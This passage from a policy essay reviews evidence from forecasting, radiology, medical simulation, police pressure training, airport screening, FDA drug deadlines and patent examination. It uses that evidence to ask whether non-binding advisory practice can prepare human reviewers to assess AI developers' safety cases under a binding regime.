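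However, the two groups also received different feedback. Members of the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. Members of the process group received monthly scores for their process and learned how the questions turned out, but they saw a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season ended. The growing gap may therefore be partly or entirely due to better feedback. If so, it supports the defender's claim that an advisory body can teach reviewers a great deal by promptly telling them how well they did.

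Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 with accountability and 0.41 without. This gap is much larger, but the comparison is weaker because, as the experimenters acknowledge, the participants were not well matched. Those without accountability had also received no training, though that probably mattered little, since trained and untrained forecasters who answered for outcomes were about equally accurate. A bigger problem is that the group without accountability received no feedback on their reasoning or accuracy.

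Process accountability also had an advantage. Other forecasters read the participants' written reasons and could then revise their own forecasts. They revised 10.6 percent of the time after reading reasons from the process group and 8.2 percent of the time after reading reasons from the outcome group. When they revised, their accuracy improved by about the same amount in both cases. A safety agency needs reviewers who can explain a conclusion to colleagues, so it would lose this advantage by scoring them only on whether they were right.

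In practice it couldn't score them that way on rare catastrophes, because these don't provide the clear, early answers the forecasters received. Tetlock and Mellers add that a sound warning can later look mistaken because someone acted on it and prevented the harm. AI safety reviewers will therefore mostly have to answer for their process.

### Money and importance

Experimenters can also raise the stakes by paying for accuracy, and the effect depends on the task. Patil and colleagues describe a 2011 study by de Langhe and others in which people earned bonuses for good results, a form of outcome accountability. The bonuses lowered performance on simple tasks that called for step-by-step analysis but raised it on tasks in which people had to judge a pattern as a whole. Safety review includes both kinds of work, since checking a test score requires analysis and the final verdict is closer to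 judging a pattern.

Rewards can also lead people to abandon a useful method. In a 1986 experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen explained a decision rule to participants. Those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use it, apparently because they hoped to find something better. Patil and colleagues see departing from the rule as a possible source of new ideas, which it could be when the official method is poor. But if a test protocol is the best available, reviewers who depart from it whenever a case feels important will make more mistakes.

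Outside the laboratory, people can often improve the measure they are judged by without improving their work. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. An agency that rewarded examiners for decisions that survived appeal could create a similar problem, because the easiest way to earn the reward would be to approve anything a developer was likely to appeal if it were rejected.

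Tetlock and colleagues point out in the 1989 paper that making a judgement more important has increased overconfidence in experiments, whereas having to justify it has reduced overconfidence. The sceptic's premise groups these effects together, because a binding decision matters more and also has to be justified. If the experiments are a good guide, the benefit comes from having to give reasons. An advisory body can require its reviewers to do that, and higher stakes without such a requirement could make their judgement worse.

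### Facing an opponent

The 1989 experiment also suggests how expecting opposition affects people's thinking. Most participants leaned liberal, so those who expected to meet a conservative were usually preparing for someone who disagreed with them. When they wrote their thoughts before taking a position, they covered both sides about as evenly as people who expected to meet someone whose views they didn't know. But their thinking was less complex, and they shifted their stated opinions towards the conservative's.

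A developer is a similar opponent, because every reviewer knows that it wants approval. Arguing regularly with developers should expose reviewers' weak objections, but it could also teach reviewers to drop sound ones. Buhl and colleagues propose a "risk case", in which a third party argues against the developer. This might help because reviewers would have a known opponent on each side and could no longer please everyone by moving in one direction.

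Hostile scrutiny can also make people stubborn. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and had to answer to a sceptical board. According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, people who regard their audience as illegitimate may assert their views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task. A regulator in its first lawsuit against a powerful company could easily react in either of these ways, and its reviewers might then learn more about defending decisions than about making good ones.

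Reviewers facing a staged challenge should know about it before they reach a verdict, and the challenger should be someone whose judgement they respect. It would also help if they didn't know in advance which side the challenger would take. Someone who always attacks the safety case is easy to prepare for, and reviewers may come to treat the exercise as a formality. An advisory body can vary the challenger's position from case to case, whereas a regulator faces a real developer that will nearly always argue for approval.

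### The same radiologists in the clinic and in a test

Most of these experiments used tasks that participants didn't do for a living. A closer test of the premise would have the same professionals judge the same cases twice, once with real consequences and once without. Studies of radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) come close to this. In a screening clinic, radiologists decide whether a woman should return for further tests. If they miss a cancer, she may be treated too late, and a false alarm causes anxiety and may lead to a needle biopsy. When they read mammograms as a test of their skill, the woman's care doesn't depend on their answer.

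Gur, Bandos, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, gave nine experienced radiologists mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. The set contained more abnormal cases than usual. The researchers compared the radiologists' new recommendations with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another there (P < .01).

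This is what the sceptic would predict. The researchers looked at both sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers caught, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly left alone. A reader who only became more willing to recall patients would gain sensitivity and lose specificity, so an overall advantage in the clinic suggests that readers there were better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The smaller spread between readers is easier to explain by recall thresholds. Clinics have guidelines on how many women to recall, which may keep radiologists closer together than in a laboratory, where each can decide how cautious to be. An agency could get some of that consistency from shared instructions without making its reviews binding.

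Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got the opposite result. They studied ten readers in the public screening programme of New South Wales, Australia, who had a median of 19 years' experience. For each reader, the researchers assembled 200 cases that the reader had reported in the previous five years. They planned to include 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 the reader had missed and a colleague had found, 20 false alarms and 160 cases correctly passed as normal.

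Five readers read their cases twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, at least four months apart. Both times they could see each woman's earlier mammograms if these were available. The other five read their cases once, in the laboratory and without the earlier mammograms. None of the readers had a time limit or knew the make-up of the set, and the researchers asked them to decide as they normally would.

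The readers' ratings separated cancers from healthy breasts better in the tests than in their original reports. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the five readers tested in their own clinic, one of the same five in the laboratory, and one of the five tested without earlier images. Sensitivity rose in all three conditions, though not significantly, and specificity changed little.

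Soh and colleagues measured agreement between the original reports and the tests on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.72 when readers took the test in their own clinic, 0.73 in the laboratory with earlier images and 0.69 in the laboratory without them. To see how consistent readers are with themselves, the researchers had five other readers go through one set twice under identical conditions, and agreement was 0.77. Moving from real work to a test therefore changed readers' decisions only slightly more than repeating a test did.

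Soh and colleagues considered whether a shift in threshold could explain the higher sensitivity in the test, but it can't account for the result alone, because specificity hardly changed. Australian standards advise clinics to recall no more than 10 percent of women at a first screening and 5 percent at later ones, so readers may have been more reluctant to recall women in the clinic than in the test. If that were the whole explanation, they should also have recalled more healthy women in the test, and specificity should have fallen.

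How the researchers selected the cases could account for much of the difference. With 10 caught and 10 missed cancers in a set, the reader's clinical sensitivity is 50 percent by design. In practice, readers missed a much smaller share of cancers, and for five of the ten readers the researchers couldn't find 10 misses in five years of work. Suppose a reader has an 80 percent chance of spotting any given cancer at any reading. On a second look at the 20 cancers, they will catch about 16, and their sensitivity will appear to rise from 50 to 80 percent even though the reader hasn't changed. The cancers that readers really miss are probably harder to see, so the actual distortion would be smaller. Still, the five other readers had a sensitivity of 70 percent both times they went through one of these sets, which suggests that 50 percent was too low a baseline.

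The Gur study may have had a bias in the other direction. Soh and colleagues point out that its radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In another study that found higher sensitivity in the clinic, readers had ultrasound and magnified images there but not in the test. The extra information, rather than the stakes, may explain the better performance in the clinic.

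Tests can also leave out earlier mammograms, which show whether something suspicious is new or has been there for years. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* notes that most previous studies found fewer false alarms when readers had these images, with no effect on how many cancers they caught. A laboratory test without them could therefore make readers look less accurate than they are at work. A practice review of an AI system could do the same to reviewers if they didn't receive the results for earlier versions of the model.

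The enriched sets also change what readers expect. About 7 in 1,000 women at a screening have breast cancer, compared with up to 20 in 200 in the Australian test sets, which is about 14 times the rate. Readers who notice how common cancers are in a test set may look harder or flag a case more readily. An advisory body that plants flaws in practice cases should expect a similar effect, and its reviewers' scores may overstate their ability.

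Location alone seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of Australian test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no significant difference overall. But no patient's care depended on the answers in either place, so the comparison doesn't show whether real consequences affect judgement.

In both studies that compared tests with clinical work, the tests still had some consequences, because the radiologists knew that researchers would examine their answers. Readers in the Australian clinics also shared responsibility, since at least two people read each case independently and one could catch what the other had missed. This made the difference between real and practice decisions smaller. The two studies found opposite results, and each design had a plausible bias, so they give little reason to think that real consequences reliably make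 skilled people better at finding faults.

These experiments suggest caution about judging individuals by their practice scores. Soh and colleagues found reasonable agreement between performance in clinical work and on tests for readers as a group, but only moderate agreement in 6 of the 15 comparisons for individual readers. An agency could probably learn from practice reviews how well its staff perform as a whole, but it would have less reason to trust one examiner's score to predict how that person will perform when decisions become binding.

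### Effort and learning

Even if consequences improved performance, reviewers might still learn the job without them. The radiologists had years of experience before anyone compared them in two settings, and most of the accountability experiments took place in a single session. None of these studies trained some people with consequences and others without, and then tested everyone under the same binding conditions. In the forecasting tournament, participants kept the same kind of accountability throughout, so the outcome group's growing lead shows that its members improved more while they answered for outcomes, but not how they would have done if the rules had changed.

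When consequences improve judgement, they may do so mainly by making people try harder. In that case, advisory reviewers may lose little by practising without them, since the extra effort should appear once their decisions have legal force. The sceptic has to show that people who practise without consequences learn different things. They might, for instance, never learn to look for evidence against a developer's claim because nobody asked them to defend an objection. The accountability experiments make this plausible, since people who expected to justify themselves attended to the evidence differently, and what people attend to affects what they can learn. But a panel of respected outsiders could ask reviewers to defend their objections during the advisory phase.

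## Training studies: when practice carries over to real work

The sceptic's third premise is that skills learned without stakes do not carry over to work with real stakes. Medicine offers much evidence on this. Doctors, nurses and students practise on mannequins, plastic models and virtual-reality simulators, where mistakes harm nobody, and researchers can then watch how they treat real patients.

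### From simulators to patients

In the meta-analysis *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of 609 studies, with 35,226 trainees, to compare simulation training with no such training. They looked separately at what trainees knew, how well they performed in a test setting (usually on the simulator they had trained on), how they behaved with patients, and what happened to the patients.

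The table gives the effects in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average trained person does better than about 69 percent of untrained people. An effect of 0.8 raises that to about 79 percent.

| Outcome | Effect in all studies | Effect in randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Test setting: time taken | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Test setting: technique | 1.09 | 0.98 |
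| Test setting: quality of the result | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| With patients: time taken | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| With patients: other behaviour | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients, such as complications | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Across all the studies, the benefit seems to shrink as trainees move from the simulator to the patient. But in the randomised trials, the effects on behaviour with patients were about as large as the effects in test settings, and only the effects on the patients themselves were clearly smaller.

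Study design probably explains much of the difference. Of the 426 studies that measured technique in a test setting, 300 tested one group before and after training, so anything else the trainees learned in the meantime counts as an effect of the training. Only 9 of the 50 studies in the "other behaviour" row used this design. The smaller effect on patients need not reflect any loss of skill, since a patient's recovery also depends on the illness and on other staff.

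These results contradict the third premise in its general form. People who had practised in simulations, where they could do no harm, performed better with real patients. But Cook and colleagues compared simulation training with no training at all, so the results don't show that it is as good as the same amount of experience with patients. Individual results also varied widely, and half the studies had 24 participants or fewer. Some of the behaviour scores were instructors' ratings, so a more experienced person was watching and could presumably step in. A regulator's first binding reviews might need similar supervision.

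Practice helped less when it was on a different task from the one tested. In two of the studies where trained people did worse on a measure of technique, they had trained on one procedure and been tested on another, such as training on gallbladder removal and being tested on appendix removal. AI safety reviewers who practiced on other kinds of argument could have similar trouble when developers move on to arguments about safeguards.

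Most of this training concerned physical procedures, such as keyhole surgery and inserting breathing tubes. Training with virtual patients is closer to a reviewer's work, because learners use a computer program to take a medical history, choose examinations and make a diagnosis. The review *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes a 2011 meta-analysis of 50 studies, which found large effects on knowledge and skill compared with no training, but small or statistically non-significant effects compared with simulations that used people. A later meta-analysis of 31 studies of technology-based training found moderate effects compared with usual teaching. These comparisons suggest that practice at diagnosis teaches people something, though a computer program may not teach it much better than other methods. They measured learners' knowledge and skill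 after training, which is weaker evidence of transfer than measuring how learners treated real patients.

The medical evidence on feedback is more mixed than theories of expertise predict. Virtual-patient programs that offered practice and feedback on performance had better results than those that did not. But Cook and colleagues were surprised to find that training with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects. They warn that chance or other differences between the studies could explain this, and their raters often disagreed about how much feedback a course contained.

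### How much real work practice can replace

Even if advisory practice helps, a regulator needs to know how much of it is worth doing. Researchers who study flight training have a measure for this, the transfer effectiveness ratio. It gives the number of hours in an aircraft that each hour in a simulator saves:

transfer effectiveness ratio = (control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) ÷ simulator hours

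In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to spend 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer while also learning to fly a light aircraft. They then counted the aircraft hours each student needed to pass a final check with an authorised examiner.

| Hours in trainer | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours | Hours saved | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Saving per additional trainer hour |
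|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | | | |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For the three-hour group, the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) ÷ 3 = 1.72, so an hour in the trainer replaced more than an hour and a half of flying. The benefit of each added hour fell quickly, which the average ratio doesn't show. Going from seven trainer hours to eleven saved only another 0.69 hours of flying, or about ten minutes for each extra hour.

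An hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor, and an hour in the aircraft cost $22, so another trainer hour paid for itself only if it saved at least 16/22 = 0.73 hours of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours in the trainer.

The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small and the averages leave out students who failed. The pass rate was 93 percent in the three-hour group and 59 percent in the eleven-hour group, though a difference of this size could easily be chance. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated when each student reached a set standard of flying. The savings by this measure were similar (4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours), but students varied so much that these differences could also have been chance.

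The same calculation works for reviewers. In the earlier invented example, new examiners needed 20 binding reviews to become competent, and examiners with two years of advisory practice needed 12. If the experienced group had completed 40 advisory reviews, the ratio would be 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. Judged purely as training, those reviews would be worthwhile only if each cost less than a fifth as much as a learner's binding review. That is possible because the cost of a learner's binding review includes the harm from wrong approvals and refusals. If returns diminish as they did for pilots, though, the first few advisory reviews would provide most of the benefit, and the second year of practice would add much less than the first.

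The pilots used the trainer and the aircraft during the same months, so they could practise a manoeuvre on the ground and soon try it in the air. Under a staged plan, reviewers would do all their practice first and may wait years to find out which parts of it were useful. A regulator could get closer to the pilots' arrangement by giving new reviewers practice cases between their early binding reviews.

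Training can also get worse as it becomes routine. In a similar experiment in 1969, 11 hours in the same type of trainer saved 11.0 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 on a comparable measure in the later experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected it was partly real. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors enthusiastic. Three years later the novelty had worn off, and instructors had less patience with machines that often broke down. A trial phase that works well in its first year could decline in the same way if reviewers come to see it as a formality.

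### Practising with pressure and without it

The medical and flying studies show that calm practice can help, but they don't compare it with practice under pressure. Police training provides a more direct test. *Effects of stress and fatigue on police officer response and recall* (Hope, 2016) reports that officers hit the target more than 90 percent of the time in static shooting tests but only 15 to 50 percent of the time in real incidents. The figures for real incidents are based on work from the 1990s, and fear is not the only difference, since suspects move and may be hard to see. Still, a sceptic could reasonably cite this gap as an example of skill that fails when the stakes are real.

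The Dutch psychologist Raôul Oudejans tested whether practising under pressure makes people perform better under pressure. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training, describes his experiment with 17 police officers, who had three one-hour practice sessions. One group practised against an opponent who fired back with coloured soap cartridges, which hurt when they hit, and the other practised on cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot less accurately at an opponent who fired back than at cardboard. Afterwards, the first group shot equally accurately at both, while the second group did as badly against the opponent as before.

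In a second experiment, *Training with anxiety* (2011), Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans trained 27 officers and found that the benefit lasted at least four months. The experiment supports the sceptic's case because officers who practised calmly did not get better at coping with pressure, even though they were practising the right skill.

In *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, Low, Sandercock and colleagues combined 14 studies, ten from sport and four from law enforcement. In each, one group practised under simulated pressure and a comparison group did not, and both then took a test under pressure. The average effect was 0.85 standard deviations in favour of practising under pressure. It fell to 0.67 when they left out an unusually large result from a study of SWAT trainees. In one golf experiment, those who had trained under pressure holed about two and a half more putts out of 25 than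 the comparison group.

Reviewers who practise without consequences may not be able to make up for it by trying harder once their decisions count. In experiments by Oudejans and Pijpers, people tried harder when tested under pressure, whether or not they had practised under it, but the extra effort improved performance only for those who had. Those people were still anxious, so the training seems to have taught them to perform despite their anxiety. Dart players who had experienced the pressure without throwing darts under it got worse in the test.

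However, the 14 studies had only 394 participants, an average of 28 each. The pressure was also mild compared with the situations it was meant to represent. The most common form was being judged, for example by a coach, followed by rewards such as money and forfeits such as cleaning a changing room. Police officers faced soap cartridges instead of bullets. Simulated threats can still be quite stressful. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking studies, describes experiments in which officers' self-rated anxiety more than doubled when a cannon fired plastic pellets at their legs.

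The tests also usually involved the same skill and the same kind of pressure as the training, so the results don't show that people learned to stay effective under pressure in general. Only one of the 14 studies tested participants again after a delay. In another, young cricketers who had trained under pressure did better in competition than a comparison group, but the researchers measured their overall performance rather than how they did at tense moments.

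An advisory body could use the same methods. Participants in these experiments faced no legal consequences, and being judged by someone who mattered to them often created enough pressure. Low and colleagues also cite laboratory evidence that training with mild anxiety helps people under greater anxiety. So questioning by an outside panel might help prepare reviewers for an appeal, even if the only consequence of losing the argument is some embarrassment. It is less clear how many sessions they would need. The three studies with more than five sessions had the smallest average effect, 0.42, but their results were so uncertain that long training could have been either very helpful or harmful.

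### From aiming a gun to judging an argument

Pressure may affect safety reviewers differently from police officers, because an officer aiming at a moving opponent needs steady hands and has perhaps a second to act, while a reviewer has weeks and can check their work. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision*, a study of marksmanship, cites a meta-analysis in which pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8 percent but only slightly increased the likelihood of decision errors. If pressure generally harms decisions less than aim, the pressure-training results probably overstate what reviewers lose by practising without it.

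Pressure can still shift the threshold at which people decide to act. In *Shoot or don't shoot* (2011), 36 police officers decided whether to fire at suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. They shot at surrendering suspects more often when the pellet cannon was switched on. The researchers described this shift as a bias towards shooting. The officers seemed to look at the same things as before but rely more on what they expected to see.

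An agency could detect that a developer's threat to sue had shifted a reviewer's threshold only if it had the reviewer's scores from before and after the threat. Advisory practice could provide the earlier scores, but reviewers would also need to judge some practice cases under realistic pressure to learn whether it tends to make them stricter or more lenient.

Arrests involve more of the skills reviewers need, because officers have to talk to the suspect and choose how much force to use. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) found that more anxious officers communicated less well and used force less proportionately. Anxiety might have caused these problems, or handling the arrest badly might have made officers anxious. The closest equivalent for reviewers is a hearing where they must explain a finding to a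 hostile expert and recommend a remedy that fits the danger.

More training of the usual kind may not prepare people for high-pressure encounters. *Effects of reflex-based self-defence training on police performance* (Renden, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2017) compared regular police training with a course that taught officers to anticipate attacks and respond using their natural reflexes. Only the new course improved officers' performance in high-pressure arrests. An agency that wants reviewers to withstand a developer's objections should therefore have them practise answering those objections, since writing more reports may not teach them how.

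Too much pressure during practice could interfere with learning to analyse evidence. In *The risk of being shot at*, an experiment with 36 armed officers at a shooting workshop, stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Yet officers in the more realistic exercise felt they had learned more. Someone reading a safety case has to remember what each test covered while checking whether the conclusion follows, which relies heavily on working memory. So it may be sensible for new reviewers to learn this calmly and face deadlines and hostile questioning later. Low and colleagues found that novices can benefit from early pressure, but those novices were learning physical skills, which probably depend less on keeping a long argument in mind.

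None of these experiments asked people to judge a long written argument. Auditors, judges and safety inspectors would be better test subjects because they often decide whether a file of evidence is good enough. Researchers could give trainee inspectors the same closed cases and feedback, but make half of them defend each verdict to an opposing expert. Both groups would then handle their first contested inspections. If the inspectors who had practised without opposition did as well as the others, the police results would probably matter little for reviewers. If they abandoned sound findings under challenge more often, an advisory phase without opposition would be poor preparation.

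### Planting known cases in real work

Airport screeners can get scored feedback while doing their real job. Nearly all the bags they X-ray are harmless, so they could work for years without learning whether they would notice a bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners then learn from a message whether they caught the test item or missed it. A miss puts no passenger in danger, because the item was never in the bag.

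Planting test items in airport screening gives screeners feedback without legal consequences. Screeners cannot tell in advance whether an item is planted or real, so they have to treat every bag as if it mattered. The airport records which threats each screener misses and can choose practice images accordingly. Screeners may still worry about how a supervisor will use the record, so the tests have some stakes for them, though none for passengers.

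An agency could similarly plant flaws in safety cases. An outside team might change a test report so that it no longer covers the model's latest version, or remove a condition that the conclusion depends on. Within days of giving their verdicts, the reviewers would learn which flaws they had missed. This would give them some of the fast, clear feedback that real catastrophes are too rare to provide.

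The method would be harder to use in safety review than in an airport, mainly because reviewers see far fewer cases. A screener can look at hundreds of bags in a shift, while a reviewer might complete ten safety cases in a year. If each case had one planted flaw and the reviewer found seven, their hit rate would be 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 35 to 93 percent. The agency couldn't tell whether the reviewer was poor or excellent. It could get more data by testing reviewers on parts of a case, such as a single test report, though this would be weaker evidence of whether they could judge a whole case.

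False alarms are also difficult to count. Airport staff can open a suspicious bag and find out whether it contains a weapon. But if a reviewer objects to a passage that nobody tampered with, the objection might be mistaken, or the reviewer might have found a real flaw that the developer and the outside team both missed. Planted flaws therefore give a hit rate but don't reliably measure how well reviewers tell flawed passages from sound ones, and a reviewer could raise their score by objecting to almost everything. Having several experts examine each objection that doesn't match a planted flaw would help, but it would be expensive.

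Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers might learn the habits of the people who write the flaws and become good at finding altered dates or missing conditions, but still miss a subtle mistake in how a developer tested its model. The agency could reduce this risk by using flaws found in earlier cases and by changing the outside team from time to time.

An advisory body could test reviewers with planted flaws more easily than a regulator could. In a binding review, a planted flaw left in the file by mistake could affect the decision and give the developer grounds for appeal. The regulator would have to use a separate copy of the file or limit the exercise to old cases, which reviewers would recognize as a test. During an advisory trial phase, a developer could agree to the exercise in advance, and the worst result of an error would be a misleading comment that someone later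 had to withdraw.

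## Records of working reviewers: deadlines, repetition and feedback

If binding work makes reviewers careful and decisive, as the sceptic assumes, people who have done it for years should be both. Records of their decisions are harder to interpret than experiments, because easy and difficult cases aren't usually assigned to reviewers at random. But the records cover thousands of real decisions, and some span more than a decade.

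### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return set deadlines. The FDA had six months to review a priority drug, such as one that significantly improves on existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, to review a standard drug. It had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Its decisions were already legally binding, so its record shows what happened when Congress added deadlines and a penalty for missing them.

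Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a drug in its fourth month. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not peak at six months.

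Carpenter and colleagues then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, using 337 drugs from the deadline years. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from their reported coefficients and standard errors.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
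| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

A black-box warning is the most serious kind on a US drug label. The comparison adjusts for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's previous approvals. Withdrawals are rare, which makes their interval so wide that the figure of 6.9 means little on its own.

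Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label's wording and may consult an outside advisory committee. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee. Someone reviewing an AI model might similarly spend most of the available time on test results and then hurry through the conditions of approval, such as who may use it.

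The link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems has been controversial since Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported it in 2008. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes and published new numbers, but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusions still held. On the new count, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could noticeably change the result.

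FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 article in *Time Enough for Safety*, objecting that it omits obvious confounding variables and that its data contain several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. In a set of new medicines that included biologics, other researchers later found 1.9 times as many safety events (interval 1.2 to 3.1) after approvals near a deadline. Some link seems more likely than not, but it is probably much smaller than the withdrawal figure suggests.

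Even a solid link wouldn't prove that deadlines caused the problems. The FDA didn't randomly choose which drugs to approve near a deadline, and difficult drugs may take longer to review and cause more trouble later. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs with similar known characteristics, but they acknowledge that this can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

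Reviewers might also have missed the problems even with more time. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that drugs with priority review or a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily quantified information generally didn't predict these problems. They conclude that the problems might be unavoidable with current review data. But an experienced reviewer can notice things in a file that are hard to quantify, so the study doesn't show that extra time is useless.

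Reviewers may also rush when no rule tells them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that US drug approvals were unusually common in December, at the ends of months and in the week before Thanksgiving. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals, compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals rose before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reported adverse effects, including deaths.

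Cohen and colleagues found no sign in the US data that companies were timing their applications to get a lax December review. The December drugs were also no more novel in their chemistry or function than other drugs. Their explanation is that officials like to finish pending work before a new period starts. They add that faster approval could still benefit patients if regulators are normally too cautious. Nobody penalised officials for missing these informal deadlines, so an advisory body could develop the same habit.

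Deadlines also don't give reviewers the feedback they need to improve. Among new medicines that later had safety problems, the first problem emerged a median of 4.2 years after approval. A reviewer could assess many more drugs in that time without knowing about the mistake. Reviewers learn even less from refusals. Carpenter and colleagues had to exclude unapproved drugs from their analysis because the FDA didn't consistently release the data. Without that data, no one can calculate how well reviewers told safe drugs from dangerous ones, or whether the deadline only lowered their threshold for approval.

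An advisory body can set deadlines, so reviewers who will later have to meet them can practise, as sceptics reasonably argue they should. It can also find out how long a sound review takes before the law fixes a limit. If its reviewers regularly find important faults in the fifth week, for example, a binding limit of 30 days is too short, and more practice may not be enough to fix that.

### Patent examiners who get less time

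Patent examiners also make binding decisions. They search for earlier inventions and decide whether an application meets the legal requirements, such as being new and not obvious. According to Frakes and Wasserman, US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. The patent office expects examiners to work faster as they rise in rank, so each promotion cuts their time per application by about 10 to 15 percent. Those at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom.

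Senior examiners also grant more patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that in data on 1.4 million applications, examiners at pay grade 14 had a grant rate 29 percent higher than those at grade 7. Experience may make examiners better at recognising good applications, or stricter examiners may be more likely to leave. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent research, mentions earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that more experienced examiners grant more patents and had some evidence that departures didn't fully explain the difference.

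Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, tried to isolate the effect of time by following the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which reduced the time they were allowed per application. Following the same people removes any fixed difference between lenient and strict examiners. It also helps to separate the effect of time from that of experience, which builds up gradually rather than jumping at each promotion. They found that promoted examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

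The design doesn't completely isolate the effect of time, because a promotion also brings more pay and may bring less supervision. The weaker quality of the extra patents doesn't prove that examiners became worse at telling good applications from bad ones, because they could have kept that ability and applied a lower standard. But they also scrutinized applications less, which suggests that more than the standard changed, since an examiner who searches less has less evidence to go on.

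This result is awkward for the sceptic, because patent examiners have legal powers, applicants who argue back, and more practice with every year of service, yet their scrutiny fell as they advanced. They may well have become more skilled and still done less thorough work, because the patent office cut their time faster than they learned to use it well. A record of decisions shows only the combined effect of greater skill and less time, so anyone who used it to judge the value of experience would probably underestimate that value.

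Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, IPWatchdog reports. Doubling would give the most senior examiners roughly the time they had at the start of their careers, so for them the estimate stays close to conditions they have worked under. For the most junior examiners, it goes well beyond anything in the data. More time is only one of three remedies the two researchers propose in *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, a policy paper for The Hamilton Project. The others are to weaken the office's financial incentive to grant patents when its fee income is too low, and to limit repeat applications for the same invention.

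The legal default helps explain why overworked examiners grant patents instead of refusing them. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is expected to allow it. OpenAI's plan for frontier AI would have a similar default, since a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators didn't finish in time. A licensing system would have the opposite default, but that doesn't guarantee caution. Drug companies need the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, yet FDA officials still seem to approve more drugs when they are in a hurry. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because everyone can count approvals immediately, while the harm may take years to appear.

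### Journal reviewers who repeat the work

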